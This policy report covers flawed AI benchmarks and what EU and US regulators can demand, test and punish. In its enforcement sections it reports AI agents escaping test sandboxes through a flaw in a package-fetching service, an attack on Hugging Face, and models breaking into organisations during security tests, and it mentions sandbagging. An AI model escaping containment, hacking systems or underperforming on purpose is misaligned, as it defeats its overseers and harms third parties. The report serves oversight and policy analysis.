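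Models have since passed that figure. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gave scores of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 80.8% for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6. At 93.9%, Mythos Preview failed about 30 of 500 tasks. Even if all of those tasks were faulty, it must have solved at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks.

Memory is one possible explanation for how GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled which release of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. But a strong model might also guess a hidden requirement from the surrounding code. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some of the successes could be honest. It chose tasks that o3 failed to solve reliably, and o3 may have sometimes solved some of them.

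Anthropic argues that leaked answers do not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. According to *SWE-bench*, a web summary of the model's system card, Anthropic used a Claude model to estimate the probability that each fix came from memory, and ran a separate rule-based check for copied code. The method is reasonable, but it used one Anthropic model to assess another. A score above 84% is therefore a good reason to ask for the transcripts, though it doesn't prove cheating.

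The audit doesn't establish the benchmark's total error rate either. OpenAI didn't examine the other 362 tasks, and it picked the 138 because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to all 500. The method was also bad at finding tests that are too loose, because a loose test makes a task easier to pass and therefore less likely to appear among a model's failures.

Other reviewers have counted fewer faults. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. They deliberately applied a strict standard to get an upper bound, yet OpenAI's minimum is well above that range. METR found that the tests had rejected an acceptable fix in only one of 27 tasks, but its maintainers were judging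 whether they would merge the code, which is a stricter criterion than whether it works. Much of the disagreement is probably about how much a competent engineer should be expected to infer from a vague request.

The uncertainty also affects forecasts. The commenter who quoted the Mythos Preview score had a method for converting SWE-bench scores into time horizons, which gave 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method, because the horizons "could really be anything" without a known ceiling for the benchmark.

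### Who has acted so far

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same, but it couldn't make them. Anthropic published a score for Mythos Preview some weeks later. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists results.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a substitute but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and 200 were confirmed as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

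Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests were loose. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, both counts leave about 24% of the benchmark with faults that should make a correct solution fail. That implies a maximum score of about 76%, which the best model had already exceeded.

Before OpenAI noticed the problem, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* had audited the entire benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Nobody replied when this was reported on the benchmark's code repository. Artificial Analysis had more influence because it publishes a ranking that people read, but it could only remove the benchmark from that ranking.

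Epoch AI could do more with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because it maintains the benchmark. On 11 May 2026, it warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow. It released version 2 on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

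The correction raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors had made every model look worse at mathematics than it was. Such errors would matter more in a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, where they would make dangerous models look safe. The new version was also close to saturation on the day it appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part, leaving about five of its 41 private problems unsolved.

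OpenAI's role deserves some suspicion because it competes on the benchmarks it endorses and retires, and it funded FrontierMath. There is no sign that it abused that position here. It published examples that anyone can check, and the clearest evidence of leaked answers came from its own model. But a company that wanted to keep a benchmark on which it scored well could have kept quiet about the problems.

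### What European law can force

*Article 51* of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools that include benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend these thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are secondary laws it adopts under powers granted by the main law.

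Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173* places the Commission's power under Article 51(3) among the rules for classifying models. The Commission could use it to add a benchmark that brings more models under the systemic-risk duties, but not to order a developer to remove a SWE-bench Verified score from a system card.

It is also unclear whether the Commission could delete a bad benchmark from its own list. Article 51(3) allows it to "supplement" benchmarks, which normally means adding to them. The recital is broader and covers amending them, "including by supplementing". A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so a careful Commission would replace a benchmark by adding a better one and explaining why the old one should count for little.

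Replacing a benchmark would also take time. *Article 97* gives the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts for five years from 1 August 2024, and this period is extended automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission must consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act, and either institution can revoke the power at any time. In late 2025, Pulse-Z reported that the Commission had not yet used delegated acts to clarify how benchmarks would count. By then, scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre had criticised many benchmarks as narrow, opaque and open to manipulation.

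Article 55(1)(a) is more useful because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out adversarial testing. A developer that based a risk judgement mainly on a benchmark whose creator had publicly abandoned it would struggle to meet the state-of-the-art requirement. The AI Office could tell the developer that its evaluation was inadequate and expect a better one.

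Even then, the AI Office would object to the evaluation as a whole. Article 55(1)(a) names no benchmark and leaves "state of the art" undefined, so the developer could choose another defensible test. Because the duty concerns systemic risks, a developer could also keep an outdated coding score on its launch page as long as its risk assessment didn't depend on it.

### What California can force

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate, but the developer decides what is appropriate. A developer could also comply with the yearly review and still miss a benchmark's entire useful life. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI recommended the benchmark for about five months.

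The law also requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Updating these definitions could change which companies the law covers, but would not directly change which tests they use. Scott Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation. State standards for auditors, if California adopts them, might meet part of that need.

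An underused provision of SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and to describe in it what would trigger an update. If the developer included a rule for replacing outdated benchmarks, the state could hold it to that rule, but nobody can force the developer to write a good one.

Where these laws don't apply, official testers rely on persuasion, which can work. According to CEPA, a policy research centre, Britain's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before the model's release.

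### A workable updating rule

A good rule would say in advance what counts as outdated, so that nobody has to win the argument afresh each time. Any of these should trigger a review:

- The best score comes within its margin of error of the highest score that the valid tasks allow.
- A model can reproduce answers when given little more than a task's ID.
- The share of faulty tasks is as large as the differences in score that people use the benchmark to judge.
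- The developer cites the benchmark as evidence about a danger that its tasks don't involve.

The third trigger would have flagged SWE-bench Verified early. Brand and Denain estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% in June 2025. The gain over the six months before OpenAI's announcement was six percentage points, so even the lower estimate was nearly as large as the progress the benchmark was supposed to show.

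Once a review is triggered, the benchmark's owner should post a warning immediately and a correction by a fixed date. Epoch AI released a corrected set of 338 problems 32 days after its warning. It had help from AI review and the work was already under way, so a month may be ambitious for others, but a year is clearly too long.

Every score should carry a version number. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* is a good example. When Epoch found two bad problems in January 2026, it regraded existing answers where its grader was at fault. Where the problem statement was wrong, it reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. It then changed the version from 1.1.3 to 1.1.4 and recorded the reason.

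The numbering could be clearer, though. Version 1.1.0 marked a tenfold increase in the amount of text models could process, which might change scores considerably, while 1.1.2 marked a routine software update. Changing the first digit whenever old and new scores are no longer comparable would fix this. Epoch did so in February 2026, when a new harness and higher limits significantly improved scores in its SWE-bench Verified runs. It called the new version 2.0.0, retested key models, and removed older results from its default chart.

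Old and new versions should then run side by side for a while. Suppose model A scored 50% on version 1 and a later model B scores 70% on version 2. The apparent gain of 20 points has two parts:

B on v2 − A on v1 = (B on v2 − A on v2) + (A on v2 − A on v1)

The first bracket is the real difference between the models, and the second is the effect of changing the test. If A scores 60% on version 2, each accounts for 10 points. To find this out, someone has to run A on both versions before its developer withdraws it from service. Keeping both versions in use for six months, or for three major model releases, would usually be enough. If they disagree about a dangerous ability during that time, the developer should act on the more worrying result.

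Finally, each benchmark needs a named owner with a public address for complaints and a deadline for answering them. The person who audited all of SWE-bench Pro got no answer. Prandi and colleagues cite BetterBench, a project that assessed benchmarks against 46 quality criteria and found that even widely cited ones often had no maintenance plan. The owner shouldn't be a company whose models the benchmark ranks. If such a company pays for the work, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, the owner should publish what the company gets in return.

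### The trade-off over secret tests

The obvious defence against leaked answers is to keep the questions secret, because developers can't easily train on questions they have never seen. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems and reports scores on the rest.

Outsiders can't check private benchmark questions for errors. SWE-bench Verified is public, so Brand and Denain, METR and OpenAI could each examine its tasks and disagree about them. Almost all of FrontierMath was private, and its first version had been in use for more than a year before Epoch announced that a large share of the problems contained errors. To its credit, Epoch found the errors and published the count. A less careful or less honest owner could have left them in place without readers knowing.

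Secrecy can also make results less precise. To protect the problems, Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, through another company's servers. The servers failed so often that Epoch scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of the full set.

A test may not be secret from everybody. OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath under its funding arrangement. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but its competitors have reason to want separate scores published for the shared and unshared parts.

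The best compromise is probably a private test with a public sample and an outside reviewer who can see everything under a confidentiality agreement. The owner could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question set at the start, so that it couldn't secretly change the questions later, and release the questions once it retires them. Outsiders could then check old scores, even if too late to affect the original decision. Questions about weapons may never be safe to release, in which case the confidential reviewer has to do all the checking. The United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, according to CEPA. Its questions should be hard to game, but the public cannot check whether they are any good.

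### Should the law name the test?

Requiring every developer to run the same official test would make results comparable and stop companies from choosing the benchmark on which they score best. The main objection is that developers would then train for that test, whether or not it measured the danger that worried lawmakers.

SWE-bench Pro is strong evidence for the objection. In February 2026 it looked like the sensible replacement, and OpenAI, which has far more technical staff than most regulators, recommended it to the entire industry. If a government had written that advice into law, developers would have been legally required for the following months to report a score from a benchmark with roughly 30% of its tasks broken. The Commission would have needed another delegated act to undo the requirement, while OpenAI could retract its recommendation with a blog post.

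Mandating today's public benchmarks would also give official approval to tests with blind spots. If several governments each chose their own tests, developers could face a patchwork of overlapping requirements. CEPA raises this concern about the growing number of national institutes.

Still, developers should not have sole control over the choice, because they have an interest in keeping tests that make them look good. A better legal duty would require developers to keep their tests up to date without prescribing what the tests contain. A developer would have to name the version it used, state the known error rate, explain which danger the result bears on, and replace the test within a fixed period once a trigger occurred. The AI Office could reasonably read most of these requirements into "state of the art" under Article 55(1)(a) without new legislation. In California, either developers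 would have to include them in their frameworks voluntarily or the legislature would have to amend SB 53.

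## What can the EU's AI Office demand, test and punish?

On paper, the AI Office has all seven powers, from asking questions to ordering a halt. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which formally makes most decisions. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In the first four months it sent requests for information and, as far as is publicly known, took no stronger action.

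| Article of the AI Act | Power | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel alerts the AI Office to a risk | None |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | Requests in August and again in the autumn |
| 92 | The AI Office or its experts evaluate a model | None |
| 93 | The Commission requests changes, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall | None |
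| 101 | The Commission imposes a fine | None |

### Who can raise the alarm

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a model. The AI Office doesn't have to act on an alert, but an alert is one of the grounds for testing a model. If it gives good reasons, the panel can also ask the Commission to question a developer, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.

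Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three other channels. Employees and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on another developer's model (downstream providers) can lodge a formal complaint that the developer has broken its duties. Members of the public can use a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. An independent researcher who finds that a system card overstates a result therefore has no formal channel for reporting it, and would have to persuade the panel, an insider or a downstream company to raise it.

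A downstream company that complains about a developer risks higher prices or losing access. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential. The final rules have no clause requiring this, but they let complainants comment before the Commission closes a case.

### Demanding information

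Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that developers must keep under the Act, plus any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. If a safety report seemed doubtful, the AI Office could ask how many trials a 0% result was based on, which safeguards were on, and which test runs the developer left out.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a developer intentionally or negligently "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. An accurate answer that leaves out a condition of the test also counts as "incomplete".

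The phrase comes straight after the duty to answer Article 91 requests, so it most naturally covers what a developer tells the Commission and probably doesn't cover a launch page. But the AI Office can ask the developer to confirm a published claim in writing. If the developer repeats the claim without the missing conditions, it risks a fine. If it adds them, the AI Office gets a correct version that the public hasn't seen.

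Developers probably had to answer the AI Office's first requests for information, but no court has ruled on the point. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request, with no exception for simple ones.

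### Testing the model

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the developer's answers to its questions were insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the panel. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it starts. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before it requests access. The request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusal.

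The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). This was still a draft in April 2026. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for:

- access through an API or from inside the company
- the source code and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves
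- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs.

Access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logs that would record the tests.

This access is far better than what outside testers usually get by consent. Access to a model's internals could support an audit at AAL-2 and meet part of what AAL-3 requires. Uuk notes that when METR evaluated OpenAI's o3, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model). Deeper access gives testers a better chance of catching this. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping the developer from watching the tests, which switching off the logs would do.

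Developers used to decide whether to give the Commission access. In May 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had offered access, while talks with Anthropic hadn't reached that stage, KFGO reported. The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses a formal request.

The regulation doesn't say how long an evaluation should last. Each decision sets a deadline for the developer to provide access, and the Commission then decides how much time its testers need. Uuk wanted the rules to tie the length to the model's complexity and risk. The Commission's discretion is still better than a developer giving testers four working days, if the Commission is willing to allow enough time.

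Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test a model with and without its safeguards, but the final text doesn't include one. It does require access to every element of the model that the evaluation needs. That ought to cover a version without safeguards, though a developer could dispute that.

The regulation doesn't oblige the Commission to publish its findings, which is the most serious gap for people who rely on safety reports. The AI Office could find that a system card was badly wrong and settle the matter with the developer while customers kept reading the original. Uuk had asked for published summaries with trade secrets removed.

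The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When choosing them, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with AI providers, and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. Developers can object to an expert who doesn't meet the criteria.

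These rules are stricter than the draft, which didn't require experts to declare their interests, but a recent contract with a developer still doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The European Medicines Agency looks back three years when it restricts experts who have worked for drug companies. The regulation also doesn't stop an expert from taking a job with a developer straight after evaluating its model, although Uuk proposed a 12-month wait. He accepted that evaluators should be able to come directly from AI companies until August 2028, because so few other people are qualified. That exception is probably right, but it makes the lack of a waiting period after evaluations harder to defend.

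### Changing or withdrawing a model

If an evaluation finds a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures from the developer. According to the recital that explains these powers, these measures include reducing a systemic risk, restricting sales of the model, withdrawing it and recalling it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

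The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and to tell downstream companies what a model can and can't do, and the Commission can order them to correct those documents. But the Act doesn't require a public system card, and its list of measures doesn't mention attaching a correction notice to one. To get a misleading claim in a system card corrected, the AI Office would have to argue that the claim was part of a wider breach, such as a poor risk assessment.

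The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and a breach seems likely at first sight. The Commission can do this only before it opens formal proceedings. Uuk called this restriction arbitrary, but the Commission kept it. If the Commission discovered an urgent danger after opening proceedings, it would have to rely on Article 93.

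A developer would probably also challenge an interim ban in court. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, but keeping a product off the market seems to go well beyond procedure.

Losing a model would hurt many companies more than paying a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement.

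### Fines and the right of reply

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Take a developer with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

That is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover is less than that. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be 15% of its annual turnover, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence.

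The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, misleading the Commission, refusing it access to a model and ignoring a measure it requested. This is sensible, because a lower maximum for misleading answers would encourage a developer with a serious breach to hide it and risk the smaller fine.

Both the Act and the implementing regulation mention periodic penalty payments, which are daily fines for a developer that keeps stalling, but neither says when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. Uuk pointed out this gap in April, and the final text didn't fix it.

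Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Commission's rules give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing, and it can ask for more time. The reply is limited to 50 pages plus evidence and must be correct, complete and not misleading. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with trade secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file if they agree to keep it confidential.

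The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, but the Commission has only five years from the offence to impose a fine. Every formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts the five years. If a developer gives a misleading answer on 1 December 2026, the Commission has until December 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sends another request for information about the matter in December 2028, it has until December 2033. The limit is ten years from the offence, in this case December 2036, plus any time the case spends in court.

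The developer can ask the Court of Justice to review the fine. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states its safety duties briefly, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a detailed way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the EU published in July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

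The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a Model Report on each such model. The report describes the risks they considered, the tests they ran and the safeguards they chose, and explains why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. They must update it if they have reason to believe this justification no longer holds. They also agree to report serious incidents. They need to publish summaries of the framework and reports only where that helps assess or reduce a systemic risk, so the AI Office will often know more than the public.

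The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer started looking early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable because good evaluators are scarce. But a developer could also fail to find one because it offered too little time or access, so the AI Office should ask what terms it offered.

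Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 doesn't say that outsiders must do the testing. The commitment to outside testing comes from the Code.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has all its duties under the Act. It can show compliance by other suitable methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but it has to work out and defend those methods itself. According to Mätzler, the August requests showed that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed or to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way. In practice, the Code is therefore likely to be the benchmark for every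 developer. A signatory may also get a lower fine, because the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Foo (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about that summer's hacking incidents before they told the public. The incidents included the attack on Hugging Face and break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models at three organisations during security tests.

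Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is probably wrong, because Borak (2026) had already described them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, while others covered copyright and training data. Borak reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq applies that figure to the copyright questions alone, so it isn't clear how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

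The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This saves work for a small office, but it also means outsiders can't follow part of the supervision.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents. Virkkunen said on 9 November that it had sent them the previous Friday, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's approach to October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming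 harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

Virkkunen said the Commission had to ask again because the incident reports the companies had filed didn't give her an overall picture, and because the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A fine may persuade a developer to share what it knows, but it won't produce records of something the developer never noticed.

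In early December, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be the first step toward a fine, but it wouldn't give the AI Office new ways to investigate, because the Office can already use Articles 91 to 93.

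### Do the rules cover a model in testing?

The outcome of the two cases may depend on whether the Act applies to unreleased models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

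This argument isn't very convincing, because breaking into a company's servers is not the same as putting a model on sale. Article 55 provides a better one, since it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the Act has exemptions for research, but that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A court could still decide that the duty begins only when the particular model reaches the market, which would leave the AI Office with little power over the period before release, when a model is least understood.

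The Commission may also struggle to punish OpenAI's attack and the Anthropic incidents disclosed in July, because they all happened before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines. Defence lawyers will presumably argue that this power doesn't cover earlier conduct. The Commission could answer that the underlying duties had already applied for a year, or that poor risk management continued into August. It would have a stronger case over any misleading statement in the November replies, because that would be a new offence.

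### Staff and politics

Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began. They may have to examine the internals of frontier models from several companies at once, which takes more expertise than reading developers' answers. The scientific panel can supply experts to help them, the EU's cybersecurity agency provides support, and the AI Office has invited bids for outside technical assistance, including evaluations of AI agents, according to the European Commission.

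Several civil-society groups think this is not enough. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results and the use of computing power. They also want the Commission to be ready to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The August and November requests don't yet show whether it is, because requesting information is easy. The AI Office's abilities will be much clearer once it has to test a model whose developer disagrees with it.

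The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate. It wants the US to join a global agreement on AI, while President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to add to the tension, though there is no public evidence that these political concerns have delayed them. The AI Office is independent of AI developers but not of the Commission, which can decide not to pursue a case to avoid a dispute with the US. An outsider would find it much harder to challenge that decision than a developer would to challenge a fine at the Court of Justice.

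## What can American authorities do about a misleading safety statement?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so no American body has powers like those of the EU's AI Office. An authority that wants to act on a misleading safety statement has to use either a state law on frontier models, the first of which was California's SB 53, or a much older ban on deceiving the public. As far as is publicly known, California has not yet fined anyone under SB 53. Its one lawsuit over a frontier developer's testing relies on the older ban.

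### What SB 53 requires and forbids

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks
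- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering its risk assessments, their results and any part that outsiders played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally
- report any "critical safety incident" to the same office.

The transparency report can be part of a system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The internal-use summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The California Legislature set a deadline for reporting incidents of 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public sees only the framework and the transparency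 report, because the law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records act.

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, SB 53 also forbids large developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, their management of that risk, or their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the required reports, so it should also cover blog posts, interviews and the confidential summaries. But it is narrow, because a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An inflated score for coding or health advice would normally fall outside the ban, even if it misled many customers.

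The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer publishes a clean result for a bioweapons test and later discovers that the test harness was broken. This exception probably covers the developer if nobody had reason to suspect the harness. If its engineers had warned before publication that the harness was broken, the managers who ignored them might have been sincere, but they would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

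Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which also applies to failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and breaking one's own framework. By comparison, the European developer in the earlier example, with a turnover of €20 billion, faces a maximum of €600 million. The California Legislature weakened the bill in late amendments that added the good-faith exception, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

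In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards because the model was rated High for cybersecurity, while OpenAI said the framework required them only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. A developer that writes an ambiguous rule can therefore argue for the lenient reading when somebody tries to enforce it.

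Legislators don't seem to know how well the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text is based largely on California's SB 53, so a developer accused of a false statement could probably raise a similar good-faith defence. As in California, the attorney general brings the case, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. The maximum for later violations is $3 million. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

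New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers and publish annual reports. This office may matter more than the higher fines. California's emergency office receives documents, but SB 53 doesn't require any agency to routinely check whether transparency reports are accurate.

### What counts as deception in general law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects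 a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when making it.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To establish that a practice is fraudulent, the state must show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, but it needn't prove intent or find a customer who lost money. The state can also base an "unlawful" claim on a breach of another law, which could in principle include SB 53. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* had already given AI companies notice that the Unfair Competition Law might apply to them, by describing how the state's consumer-protection law covers businesses that develop, sell and use AI.

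Under these tests, a reader could fairly conclude from the sentence "we tested under strict controls" that the developer had secured the test environment against the models inside it, and that someone was watching closely enough to notice an escape. No reasonable reader would take the sentence as a guarantee that no model could ever escape.

A court would then compare that meaning with the facts. In the July 2026 test, the environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages, and the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The flaw alone wouldn't make "strict controls" misleading, because careful precautions sometimes fail. Failing to notice escaped agents for weeks would be much harder to reconcile with the statement.

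Materiality could be difficult to prove. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to draft emails may not care how OpenAI secures its research network, though a bank deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its systems presumably does. Hugging Face suffered the attack, but not because it relied on OpenAI's statements about its testing.

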